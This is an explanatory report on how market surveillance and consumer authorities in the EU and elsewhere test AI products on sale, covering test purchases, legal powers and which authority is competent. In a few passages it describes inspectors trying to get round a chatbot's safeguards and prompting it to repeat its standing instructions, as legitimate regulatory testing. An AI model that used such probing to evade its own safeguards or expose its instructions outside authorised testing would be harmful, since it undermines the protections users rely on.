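# How market surveillance authorities test AI products already on sale

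## Market surveillance and AI products: the basic ideas

In market surveillance, public authorities check products that are already on sale. This applies to most manufactured goods, from toys and kettles to industrial machines, and in the European Union it now applies to artificial intelligence too. The national body that does the checking, called a market surveillance authority, can order a company to change, withdraw or recall a product. The EU's general rules are in Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, and the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, extends them. The Regulation's references to products now include every AI system within the Act's scope, as the European Commission's *Article 74* page sets out.

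### How an authority checks an ordinary product

The maker of a radio-controlled toy car assesses it against the EU rules for toys and radio equipment, signs a declaration that it conforms, and puts the CE mark on it. For some products, the maker must also bring in an independent testing body. Nobody in government approves the car before a shop sells it. The EU Product Compliance Network's *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025), a handbook that national authorities and EU expert groups wrote for inspectors, divides what authorities do afterwards into four steps: choosing targets, taking samples, assessing compliance and following up.

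No authority can check every product, so authorities start where harm is most likely or would be worst. In choosing, they consider the maker's record, the number of cars sold and complaints from parents. Inspectors usually take samples without warning the company, which could otherwise hand over an unusually good one. A single car is enough if the suspected fault is in the design, such as a missing safety device, because every car of that model will have it. A laboratory then tests the car while officials check its markings, instructions and technical file. The authority has to prove that the samples break the rules. It is then up to the company to show, if it can, that the rest of the production series does not have the fault.

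An authority that finds a fault normally asks the company to put things right voluntarily, and issues an order only if the company does not. If the risk is serious and urgent, the authority can order a recall at once and hear the company's side later. It also alerts the other national authorities through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system.

In a recent campaign, authorities from 13 European countries collected 88 radio-controlled toys, two-thirds of them online, and laboratories found that 53 failed the standards on radio interference, according to the European Commission's *Radio-controlled toys tested for signal interference* (2026). By June 2026 the authorities had banned sales of 22 products and asked companies to change or improve seven. The result does not mean that 60% of all such toys are faulty. *Final report CASP 2024*, on a separate round of joint tests covering 656 products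 from high chairs to mini electric heaters, notes that authorities typically pick their samples by risk, which raises failure rates.

A product that passes inspection may still be non-compliant. *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* warns inspectors never to tell a company that its product is compliant, because they have not fully assessed the product or how the company makes it. They may only report that they found no issues.

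Regulators in some other industries start checking earlier. A pharmaceutical company must send trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, and nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live monitoring data. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses both examples to show how early a regulator can begin. Approval before sale protects the first customer, which market surveillance cannot do because children are already playing with the toy car by the time an inspector buys it.

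AI developers can also agree to let a government institute or an outside laboratory evaluate a model, often before release and sometimes with the safeguards switched off. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and account checks that stop a product from giving harmful outputs. Such an evaluation can go much deeper than anything an ordinary customer could try, but it depends on the developer's consent, and the developer has a large say in what the evaluators see and when. An authority can make a test purchase without the developer's consent, buying the product or signing up for it as a customer would, under a cover identity if necessary, but it can't examine the product as deeply.

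### Systems, models and the companies behind them

An AI product usually has at least two layers, often with a different company responsible for each, whereas a toy car is one object with one maker.

An AI product may be built on a general-purpose AI model, which can competently do many different tasks and be built into many different products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test, under which a model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its own enforcement on them.

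The AI system is the layer above the model, and is the product a person uses. The Act defines it as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. According to Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the head of the Act, a model is an essential component of a system but is not a system on its own. It becomes part of one only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. In a chatbot, those components include the screen the user types into, the company's standing instructions to the model, filters on inputs and outputs, and any connected tools such as web search.

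The Act also classifies those involved by what they do. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in professional work. In an example from the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page, the company that develops a CV-screening tool is a provider and the bank that screens applicants with it is a deployer. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home is neither a provider nor a deployer.

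Placing on the market means supplying a system or model on the EU market for the first time, in the course of business, whether for money or free of charge. Most of a provider's duties begin at that point. The marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* confirms that the Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, did not change any of these definitions.

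### The definitions applied to five cases

A free chatbot on the web is clearly made available on the market, because the company supplies it in the course of business, even if it charges nothing. If the company also trained the model, it is the provider of both the model and the system. Under Recital 97, the model counts as placed on the market along with the system, so the company has the duties for models as well as those for systems.

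Many developers also offer a model through a programming interface, or API, which lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. The Commission's guidelines list this as a way of placing a model on the market. The customer gets something close to the bare model, which by the wording of Recital 97 is not yet an AI system. A customer who adds a user interface and sells the result becomes the provider of an AI system. This distinction matters because the market surveillance rules refer to products and AI systems, while the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models and some AI systems, enforces the duties on models.

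Other developers publish the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine its answers, for anyone to download. The developer is then the provider, and according to the guidelines, the website that hosts the files is not. Someone who downloads the weights and alters them becomes the provider of a new model only if the alteration is large. The Commission's yardstick is whether the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Published weights also let outsiders examine a model in ways that a chatbot does not, because a chatbot limits them to black-box tests, which use only inputs and outputs.

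Suppose a toy company sells a talking bear whose conversation comes from a rented model. The toy company is the provider of the system, and the model's developer is normally the provider of the model. If the developer rented the model to a toy maker outside the EU, the Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market once the bear goes on sale there. But if the developer had clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU, the toy maker takes on the duties of a model provider instead, so a small firm could be responsible for a model it did not train and cannot inspect.

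The hardest case is a model that nobody outside the developer uses. Recital 97 exempts purely internal processes from the duties for models if the processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It also states that models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models, should always be subject to the relevant duties. These two statements are difficult to reconcile for a powerful unreleased model.

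Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, treats as open the question of whether the Act covers AI systems that developers use internally. The arguments for coverage are that the Act applies to "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union, and that it can apply where somebody uses a system's output in the Union. The arguments against rest on the exemptions for systems that exist solely for scientific research and development, and for research and testing before a system goes into use. Pistillo concludes that the Act arguably does cover internal use unless its only purpose is scientific research. A developer whose model mainly helps to build the next model would presumably invoke the scientific research exemption.

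The legal answer makes little difference to an inspector who buys products to test, since a model used only inside the company is not for sale. Internal use can last a long time. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Kwon and Casper add that internal use leaves none of the traces that products on the market leave in user reports, press coverage and outside research. Internal versions may also lack the safeguards in the versions customers use. Some models fall between general sale and internal use because the developer supplies them only to some customers. GGI Global Alliance's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) discusses one example, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

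### The argument for testing what is on sale

The companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, are mostly in the United States and China. Governments there have some chance of seeing a model early, through agreement or pressure. Most other governments have no such agreements and little to offer in exchange for them. Even in the EU, a national authority cannot itself enforce the duties on models, because the Act reserves that power for the Commission.

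Nearly every state has a market where these models are sold in some form, and it usually also has officials whose job is to check products. The list of national contact points on the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page includes Latvia's Consumer Rights Protection Centre and Lithuania's communications regulator, neither of which is an AI laboratory. The Act applies to any provider that places a system or model on the EU market, even if the provider is based outside the EU. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes this rule in the amended text.

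One can argue from these facts that a state with no privileged access to frontier models can still learn about and limit their risks by testing what companies sell on its market. The argument has five premises.

1. An authority can lawfully obtain the product and test it.
2. The authority has competence over the product, and there is a legal duty to test it against.
3. The test shows how the product behaves for users.
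4. That behaviour shows the risks of the model inside.
5. The authority can act on what it finds.

The talking bear shows what each premise requires. Suppose an inspector buys one, asks it a question a six-year-old might ask, and hears it explain how to light a match. The first premise requires that the inspector was entitled to buy the bear and to question it without saying who was asking. The second requires that the bear fall within this authority's remit and that some rule in force oblige the toy company to prevent such an answer, however shocking it is. The third concerns generalising from one conversation to many, because the inspector heard the bear on one afternoon, in one language and with one set of questions, but wants to draw a conclusion about what children in general will hear.

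The fourth premise is about the model rather than the bear. The inspector has tested only the two in combination, so a bad answer doesn't show which is at fault. Perhaps the model readily tells anyone how to light a match, in which case every other toy that uses it may have the same weakness. Or perhaps the developer's own chatbot would have refused a child, and the toy company wrote poor instructions or left out a filter. Anyone relying on this premise must also be able to say what it shows about the model if the bear answers every question impeccably. Finally, the fifth premise requires an effective remedy. Taking the bear off the shelves protects the children who would have owned it, but whether this limits the model's risks depends on what happens to the model, which the developer may be renting to a hundred other companies.

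The first, second, third and fifth premises are enough for ordinary consumer protection, and an authority that could rely on those alone would still have good reason to test chatbots and talking toys. The larger claim about states without privileged access also needs the fourth premise, which lets an authority learn about a frontier model from a finding about a toy bear. The second and fifth premises distinguish an authority from other buyers, such as universities and consumer groups, which can question the bear and speculate about the model inside but cannot order a recall.

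## Powers to buy, inspect and test a product without the developer's help

An inspector who buys a talking bear and questions it as a child would is using one of the eleven powers listed in Article 14(4) of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 (EUR-Lex, 2024). Each member state must give its authorities at least these powers in national law. It may let an authority use a power on its own decision, or require it to go through another public body or get a court's approval. An undercover purchase could therefore need a court's approval in some countries but not in others.

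### What Article 14(4) allows

Point (j), the most important for testing, lets an authority acquire samples of a product, under a cover identity if necessary, then inspect and reverse-engineer them to find breaches and collect evidence. Reverse-engineering means working out how a product functions by taking it apart or studying how it responds.

Point (d) lets officials carry out unannounced on-site inspections and physical checks of products. Point (e) lets them enter premises, land or vehicles that the company uses for its business. At a toy importer's warehouse, they could take teddy bears off a pallet and read the technical file in the office. Officials would have less to inspect at a chatbot company, which may have no local office, or only one with a sales team and no servers.

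Under point (a), an authority can require a company to provide documents, technical specifications and data about a product, and can take copies. The power extends to "embedded software", as far as the authority needs it to assess whether the product complies with EU product rules. That term suits a washing machine, whose program is on a chip inside the machine. But the software inside a talking bear may only record the child's voice, send it to a server and play the reply. Reading that code would not show the authority how the model produces the bear's answers, because the model runs on the server.

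The rest of point (a) is more useful for AI products because it covers technical information in any format, wherever the company keeps it. An authority could use it to ask for the toy company's standing instructions to the model, filter settings and test results.

Point (b) adds information about the supply chain, the number of products on the market and other product models with the same technical characteristics. An authority could ask the toy company which AI model it rents and which of its other toys use that model, but only the developer has a list of everyone who rents it. It is less clear whether a national authority can demand that list. The developer is a provider under the AI Act, which suggests that it can. But the Act extends the Regulation's powers to AI systems rather than models, and leaves the Commission to enforce the duties on models.

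Two other points help an authority begin a case. Point (c) lets it find out who owns a website, and point (f) lets it open an investigation on its own initiative. The remaining four points concern what happens after a finding, such as corrective action, recalls and penalties.

Article 14(5) of the Regulation allows authorities to use any document, finding, statement or intelligence in their investigations, whatever its format. Under Article 11(6), an authority in one member state can use evidence from another without further formalities, so a record of Latvian officials' conversations with a chatbot could support a Lithuanian investigation. An authority with no suitable laboratory may be able to ask a public testing facility to test a product. Article 21 allows the Commission to designate these facilities for products where testing capacity is missing.

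### Using the powers remotely

Article 74 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its fifth paragraph lets authorities exercise the powers of inspection and sampling, points (d) and (j), "remotely, as appropriate". Neither the article nor the Act's recitals explains the phrase. In the legal commentary *Article 74. Market surveillance and control of AI systems*, Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025) suggest it means that an authority need not be in the same country as the company it investigates, but they find it difficult to be sure.

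In remote sampling, for example, an official in Riga might open an account with a chatbot that a company runs from California and enter prompts. The company treats the official like any other customer.

Remote inspection is harder to make sense of. Officials can arrive at a warehouse unannounced and ask to come in, but they can inspect a developer's internal computer systems remotely only if the developer gives them a login. This would save a journey but still depend on the developer. If officials instead look only at what a customer can see, the inspection adds little to a test purchase.

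If an authority has made all appropriate efforts and still cannot get information held in another member state, Article 22 of the Regulation allows it to send a reasoned request to the authority in the country where access can be enforced. The receiving authority must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. There is no equivalent procedure for information that a company keeps only in the United States or China.

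The wording of all these powers may change. The Commission is reviewing Regulation 2019/1020 as part of a planned "European product act", according to a briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

### From ordinary use to source code

The table arranges the EU powers by how much they require of the developer, starting with the least.

| Step | Legal basis | What the developer has to do | Products covered |
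|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | None needed | Nothing | Anything open to the public |
| Test purchase | Regulation 2019/1020, Article 14(4)(j); AI Act, Article 74(5) | Serve the authority as a customer | All AI systems on the market |
| Demand for information | Regulation 2019/1020, Article 14(4)(a) and (b) | Answer questions and provide documents | All AI systems on the market |
| Documentation and data sets | AI Act, Article 74(12) | Give full access, possibly online | High-risk AI systems only |
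| Source code | AI Act, Article 74(13) | Give access after a reasoned request | High-risk AI systems only |

Officials need no special power to use what is open to the public, such as a company's published safety documents or a free chatbot. A test purchase, however, can involve a contract, a payment and a false identity, and officials need a legal basis to deceive a company.

A demand for information alerts the company to the investigation. A chatbot company could then change its filters the same afternoon, whereas a kettle maker can do little about the kettles already in the shops. An authority that wants to know how the product behaves for ordinary customers should therefore finish its undercover tests before it sends the demand. It can then also compare the company's answers with what it observed.

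The powers in the last two rows apply only to high-risk AI systems, the categories for which the AI Act sets its fullest requirements. Article 74(12), as published by the European Commission, requires providers to give authorities full access to the system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data sets. The access must be relevant and limited to what the authority needs for its work. The paragraph mentions APIs as a means of reaching the documents and data, so it is doubtful that a provider must also let the authority query the model through one.

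Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou report two objections raised while the Act was still a draft. Critics pointed out that the data sets might no longer exist when an authority asked for them. Requiring companies to keep them in case an authority asked could conflict with data protection law, which generally requires organisations to hold as little personal data as possible.

Article 74(13) lets an authority access a system's source code only under two conditions. The authority must need the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity. It must also have exhausted the tests and audits possible with the provider's data and documentation, or have found them insufficient.

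Even with the source code, an authority may learn little about how a language model behaves. Source code largely determines what conventional software does, but in a language model it mainly describes the arithmetic, and the weights determine the answers. An authority that received only the code could not run the model. Article 74 does not mention weights, though a court might interpret "source code" broadly enough to include them, or might accept that they are part of the documentation.

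### What remains for an ordinary chatbot

A chatbot that suggests recipes and drafts emails is normally not a high-risk AI system, so the first three rows of the table apply to it but the last two do not. Recital 156 of the AI Act states that most AI systems have no specific requirements to meet, but adds that authorities may take measures against any AI system that presents a risk.

It is hard to say whether the third row could include the chatbot's source code. An authority could argue that Article 74(13) restricts access only to the code of high-risk systems, and that the general power in Article 14(4)(a), which covers technical information in any form, still applies to every other product. The company would reply that the AI Act is the more specific law. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou describe the general Regulation as applying wherever the Act has no specific rule, and the Act does have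 a rule on source code. The company could add that it would be strange for officials to see the code of a recipe chatbot more easily than that of a system that screens job applicants.

The company's argument looks stronger, but neither side could cite a precedent. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou found that national courts had not yet referred any questions about Regulation 2019/1020 to the EU's Court of Justice, although the Regulation had applied since July 2021.

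A second weakness of the general power is that an authority may access embedded software only as far as it needs to assess compliance with EU product rules. If few rules apply to a chatbot, the authority has few grounds for claiming that it needs the software. An authority investigating an ordinary chatbot will probably have to work with a customer account, a record of its conversations and whatever documents the company provides on request.

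### What counts as a sample of an online service

When an authority buys a kettle, it can seal it in a bag, test it, keep it for a year and test it again. If the maker disputes the result, a second laboratory can examine the same kettle. An authority that subscribes to a chatbot has only an account and a log of its conversations. The product stays on the company's servers, and the company can change it between messages.

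It is debatable whether an account is a "sample", since point (j) was plainly written with physical objects in mind. There is a good argument that it is, because the AI Act treats AI systems as products and allows authorities to acquire samples remotely. Many AI systems exist only as online services, so the rule on remote sampling would have little purpose if a sample had to be a physical object. An authority may not need to settle this question, because Article 14(5) lets it use the log as evidence whether or not the account counts as a sample.

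The practical difficulty is more serious. Suppose a chatbot tells a tester posing as a six-year-old how to light a match, and the company denies it. The authority can ask the same question again, but chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a different answer would not show that the authority's record was wrong. The company might also have changed the chatbot's instructions, its filters or the whole model overnight. From outside, the authority may be unable to tell whether the answer differed by chance or because the product had changed.

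The company can usually tell, because it knows when it changed the product and may have its own record of the conversation. An authority can demand both under point (a), so officials may need the company's help to confirm evidence they collected on their own. If the company deletes its records after 30 days, a request on day 31 is too late. To depend less on the company, the authority can save whole conversations with their dates and times, along with the account settings and any version number shown on the screen. It can also repeat each question many times on the first day.

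Through one account, the authority also sees only one version of the product. A chatbot may respond differently according to the user's stated age, country, language, subscription or earlier conversations. A cover identity for an online service has to fit these details, which an inspector buying from a toy shop doesn't need to consider. The company could notice an account that has a government email address or asks about matches 400 times in an afternoon, and treat it differently from other accounts.

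An inspector can't take a hosted chatbot apart, so reverse-engineering it means drawing conclusions from its replies. The inspector might change only the user's stated age and see whether the answer changes, which would suggest a filter for children. They might also try to get the chatbot to repeat its standing instructions. Both are black-box tests, which don't show the mechanism directly.

An authority can keep a stable sample of some AI models, as it can of a kettle. If a model's weights are published, the authority can download them, run the model on its own computers and give a copy to another laboratory. That sample doesn't include the filters and instructions a seller may have added to a product built on the model. The authority can also keep the talking bear, but the bear's replies come from a server, so it may stop talking if the company switches the server off.

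### Test purchases under consumer law

Consumer protection authorities in the EU have a test-purchase power that fits online services better. Regulation (EU) 2017/2394 governs their cooperation on cross-border breaches and sets out their minimum powers. Under Article 9(3)(d), they can buy "goods or services" as test purchases, under a cover identity where necessary, and inspect, observe, study, disassemble or test what they buy (EUR-Lex, 2025). Because the power covers services, they don't have to establish that an account counts as a sample.

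Article 9(3)(b) of the consumer Regulation also gives authorities a wider power to demand information. Under Regulation 2019/1020 they can demand it from economic operators, whereas here they can demand it from any person or company, and can specifically trace flows of money and data. An authority investigating the bear could therefore ask the developer of the rented model, the app store or the payment company for relevant information, even if none of them sold anything to a parent. This may be the most direct way to find out whose model a toy uses.

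The purpose is narrower, however, because the authority must be looking for an infringement of the EU laws that protect consumers' interests, such as those on misleading advertising. If the toy company advertises the bear as safe for three-year-olds, an alarming conversation is evidence about that claim. The authority cannot use these powers on the basis of a risk unrelated to consumers' interests. Article 10 also requires the powers to be proportionate and, like Regulation 2019/1020, allows member states to require authorities to apply to a court before using them.

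Authorities can use the same powers together. Article 29 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/2394 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) provides for "sweeps", in which several authorities check compliance at the same time, normally with the Commission coordinating. A sweep also lets each authority test a chatbot in its own language and from its own country.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement for this Regulation, alongside a new law on digital fairness. The Commission now coordinates large consumer cases but cannot enforce the rules itself, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). The proposal would let it investigate the largest cross-border infringements directly. Domain Brief's *Verbraucherschützer sollen Domains leichter löschen lassen können* reports that traders with no EU establishment would have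 to name a representative if they target EU consumers. This would help authorities whose letters to foreign companies now go unanswered, but it would not affect test purchases. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

### Equivalent powers in the United Kingdom, the United States and South Korea

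The United Kingdom has no counterpart to the AI Act, so its authorities rely on product-safety and consumer law. In Great Britain, *Market Surveillance Framework and Controls of Products Entering the Market of Great Britain* requires authorities to check documents and, where appropriate, to carry out physical and laboratory checks on adequate samples. Authorities may also require companies to provide any documents and information needed. These rules come from an older EU regulation on manufactured goods, so they suit physical products like the bear but probably don't cover a chatbot that exists only online. In Northern Ireland, Regulation 2019/1020 has applied since 16 July 2021, according to the Office for Product Safety & Standards guidance *EU Regulation on Market Surveillance and Compliance of Products* (2021).

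British consumer law gives enforcers some power to obtain products without the developer's help. A 2008 provision, *Power to make test purchases*, allowed enforcement officers to buy a product or enter into an agreement to secure one. The second option suits a subscription, where the customer agrees to terms and receives no physical product. Schedule 5 to the Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives consumer-law enforcers in general a similar power.

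The United States has no system of market surveillance authorities for AI. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou note that President Biden's executive order on AI relied mainly on existing enforcement bodies, such as consumer protection agencies, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection body, enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive commercial practices, and its investigators can sign up for a chatbot as customers do.

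The FTC can demand information that customers cannot see. When it investigates a possible breach, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which resembles a subpoena. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act also lets it order companies to report on their business even when it suspects no breach. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, asking how they test and monitor companion chatbots, particularly for effects on children.

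South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Under Article 40 as enacted, the Minister of Science and ICT can require AI companies to submit materials and can send officials to their premises to examine documents and other items. The minister can use these powers after discovering or suspecting a breach of certain duties, or after receiving a report or complaint about one. EU authorities need no such trigger to start an investigation. Article 40 doesn't expressly let officials buy products under a cover identity, but they can use a public chatbot like anyone else.

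An official acting as an ordinary customer can therefore learn much the same things in all four systems. The systems differ more in when the official may start questioning the company and in whether the law expressly permits a false identity.

### Limits on the tester

Companies' terms of service often forbid methods a thorough tester would use. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have prohibited customers from reverse-engineering its services, bypassing its safety measures and registering with inaccurate information. An inspector who poses as a parent and tries to get round a chatbot's safeguards could break these rules.

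An EU authority has a strong argument that such terms cannot remove its powers. The law expressly allows it to use a cover identity and to reverse-engineer what it acquires, and those powers would be of little use if a company could cancel them by contract. A university or consumer group has no comparable statute to rely on. An outside laboratory testing for an authority would be wise to get its instructions in writing, to show whose powers it was using.

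An authority may need several accounts, even if its testing is lawful, because a company that suspects a breach of its terms can suspend an account within seconds without going to court. A power to examine a sample does not obviously include a power to break into the company's servers. An inspector who gets a chatbot to reveal its instructions by prompting it is still using the product, but a test purchase cannot justify using a stolen password to read them.

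Confidentiality rules limit what an authority can publish about its tests. Article 17 of Regulation 2019/1020 requires authorities to publish information that is relevant to protecting users, but also to respect commercial secrecy and protect personal data. The AI Act has its own confidentiality rules, and Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou cite scholars who fear that these will keep information about AI systems from the public. The rules mostly restrict publication of the documents, data and code that a company provides. Findings from test purchases should be easier to publish, because an answer that any customer could get from the bear is hard to call a trade secret. But if a particular series of questions makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions, the authority has a reason to withhold some details, since publishing the whole log would teach others to do the same.

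Some tests can be crimes. Creating child sexual abuse images is an offence in the United Kingdom, even with AI. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that this liability prevented developers from testing whether their models would produce such images, and that the images could therefore be removed only after somebody had made them.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 is meant to change this. During the bill's passage, the government proposed that "authorised testers", including child-safety charities and technology companies, could examine AI tools for this ability before release. The amendments that Lord Hanson presented to the House of Lords created a testing defence that also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (Hanson, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025). The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its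 provisions came into force on 29 June, according to a summary by the law firm DWF (*Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). A tester would have to check that the defence is in force before relying on it.

The same Act creates an offence aimed at AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse images, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026). Downloading such a model to examine it could therefore also be legally risky, even for someone who never generates an image.

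The scheme for authorised testers focuses on tools that are not yet on sale. An inspector's power to buy an image generator as a customer does not by itself make it lawful to produce illegal images with the tool. Without authorisation or another legal defence, the inspector would have to leave that test to an authorised tester or the police, and could meanwhile ask the company for its records of requests its filters had blocked.

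## Which authority may act on which product

Only an authority that is competent for a product may use the EU powers described so far. For the best-known chatbots, the competent authority under the AI Act is now the AI Office in Brussels, and national authorities can act only indirectly or under other laws. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made this change by rewriting Article 75(1) of the Act. The earlier version gave the AI Office powers over some AI systems but did not explicitly make those powers exclusive. The new version makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" to supervise two groups of systems and enforce the Act's obligations on them.

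### Two groups of systems, with exceptions

The first group is systems built on a general-purpose model where the same provider developed both the model and the system. It also includes systems where one company developed the model and another company in the same undertaking, roughly the same corporate group, developed the system. Without that addition, a developer might have moved its chatbot out of the AI Office's remit by putting it in a subsidiary.

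Whether a system belongs to the second group depends on where it runs. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, imposes extra duties on platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. The AI Office supervises any AI system that is itself such a service or is integrated into one, whoever made the model. Agence Europe's *DSA, European Commission adopts its first set of designations* lists Zalando, an online clothes shop, among the first designated platforms. If Zalando added a shopping assistant built on another company's model, the AI Office would supervise it, whereas a national authority would supervise the same assistant on a smaller shop's website.

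There are four exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for systems related to the products in Annex I of the Act, such as toys and medical devices, systems for critical infrastructure, systems for the administration of justice, and some systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. These exceptions apply only to the first group, so the AI Office is responsible for an AI system inside a designated platform even if the system fits one of them.

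The AI Office has exclusive competence over deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group. Suppose an advertising agency uses an OpenAI tool to make a realistic fake video of a politician and does not disclose that it is artificial. The agency is a deployer with its own duty of disclosure, and a national authority supervises it, while the AI Office supervises OpenAI. The video could therefore lead to two investigations under the same law.

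### Six products and their supervisors

The table shows how these rules apply to each system's provider. National authorities still supervise professional users outside the provider's group in every case.

| Product | Authority for the system | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | AI Office | OpenAI develops both the model and the chatbot |
| Grok inside X | AI Office | X is a designated platform |
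| A bank's chatbot on a bought model | National authority | Different companies developed the two layers |
| A toy on a rented model | National authority | Different companies developed the two layers, and toys are an exception |
| A small firm's companion app on open weights | National authority, in most cases | The firm did not develop the model |
| A model used only by its developer | AI Office, if the Act applies at all | One company develops and uses everything |

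ChatGPT would fall within the AI Office's remit even if the Commission had not designated it under the Digital Services Act. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*), and designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that answers questions partly by searching the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being. The Commission supervises compliance with Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, because OpenAI's service is established in Ireland.

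The designation may not cover all of ChatGPT. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that it covers the part that retrieves information but not the part that talks. If so, a long conversation in which ChatGPT comforts a lonely teenager without looking anything up might fall outside the DSA's duties. The Commission's reference to mental well-being suggests a broader view, since search results alone seem unlikely to create that risk. The answer matters little under the AI Act, because OpenAI develops both parts and the AI Office has authority over the whole chatbot.

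The designation also complicates the use of evidence. Recital 32 of the amending regulation makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the starting point for assessing AI systems on designated services. But under the same recital, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Commission staff who test ChatGPT under the DSA therefore can't pass their results to colleagues working on the AI Act without the company's agreement.

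The Grok chatbot integrated into X falls within the second group because X, then called Twitter, was in the first round of designations. X and Grok's developer are also in the same corporate group. The separate Grok app, which a customer can use without X, falls within the first group because the same developer makes the model and the app.

Who supervises the bank's chatbot depends on the bank's contract with its supplier. If the bank buys access to a model and builds a chatbot under its own name, the bank is the provider of the system and a national authority supervises it. If the bank buys a finished chatbot from the model's developer, the developer remains the provider and the AI Office supervises it, while a national authority supervises the bank as a deployer. Customers can't tell which arrangement applies, because they never see the contract and the chatbot looks the same in both cases.

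Which national authority handles the bank's case depends on what the system does. Under Article 74(6), the financial supervisor is normally responsible for high-risk systems that banks use directly in their financial services, such as credit scoring. A chatbot that explains how to replace a lost card isn't high-risk, so it goes to the authority the country has chosen for such systems. The exception for financial institutions in Article 75 refers to the same rule. Oddly, this means that if a bank trained its own general-purpose model, its credit-scoring system would stay with the financial supervisor while its customer-service chatbot went to the AI Office.

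A national authority would still be responsible for the talking bear if the toy company had trained the model itself, because toys are in Annex I. But the authority can enforce the AI Act only against the toy company. If the fault seems to be in the rented model, the Commission enforces the developer's duties. Article 88(2) allows a national authority to ask the Commission to use its powers over models when the authority needs this for its own work. This may be a way to get the developer's customer list, which the authority might have no power to demand itself. If the bear were a high-risk system, the authority could also use Article 75(3) to ask the AI Office to enforce access to missing information about the model, and the AI Office would have to supply what it considered relevant within 30 days.

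In the fifth case, a small firm downloads a model's published weights, adds a personality and a voice, and sells subscriptions to a digital friend. Somebody else developed the model, so a national authority is competent to act on the app. If the firm retrained the model so heavily that it counted as the provider of a new one, the model and the system would have the same provider, and responsibility for the app would move to the AI Office. An inspector cannot tell how heavily the model was retrained just by talking to the digital friend.

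When only the developer uses a model, no national authority supervises the provider under the AI Act. The developer both provides and deploys any system it builds for its own staff, so the AI Office supervises it in both roles. The Commission also has sole power to enforce the duties that apply to the model. Whether those duties apply before release became a practical question in the summer of 2026.

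### What national authorities keep

A national authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request under Article 75(2a) if it has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach within the Office's remit. The authority names the company, describes the facts, identifies the provisions it thinks the company infringed, and sends the request through its country's single point of contact.

The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request, but it does not have to open a case. It has up to four months to announce that it will use its powers or to explain why it won't, and a chatbot may be running on a different model by then. If it goes ahead, it must keep the contact point informed of major developments and the outcome.

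Article 75a(2) provides a second, less formal route, under which an authority that has only "reason to suspect" a breach may ask the AI Office to assess the matter. The provision does not specify what the request must contain or set a deadline for a reply. An authority that has little more than one alarming conversation could start there and send the formal request once it has better evidence.

Under Article 75a(5), the AI Office may also ask a national authority to carry out an investigation, inspection or other fact-finding measure in its own territory, on the AI Office's behalf and for its account. The national officials use their powers under national law. For example, the AI Office could ask the Latvian authority to find out how a chatbot answers questions in Latvian. The AI Office can also appoint national experts and investigative teams if their own authority agrees.

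The AI Office must notify a country's market surveillance authority before restricting or withdrawing a system on that country's market. The authority can then object, but it cannot veto the decision.

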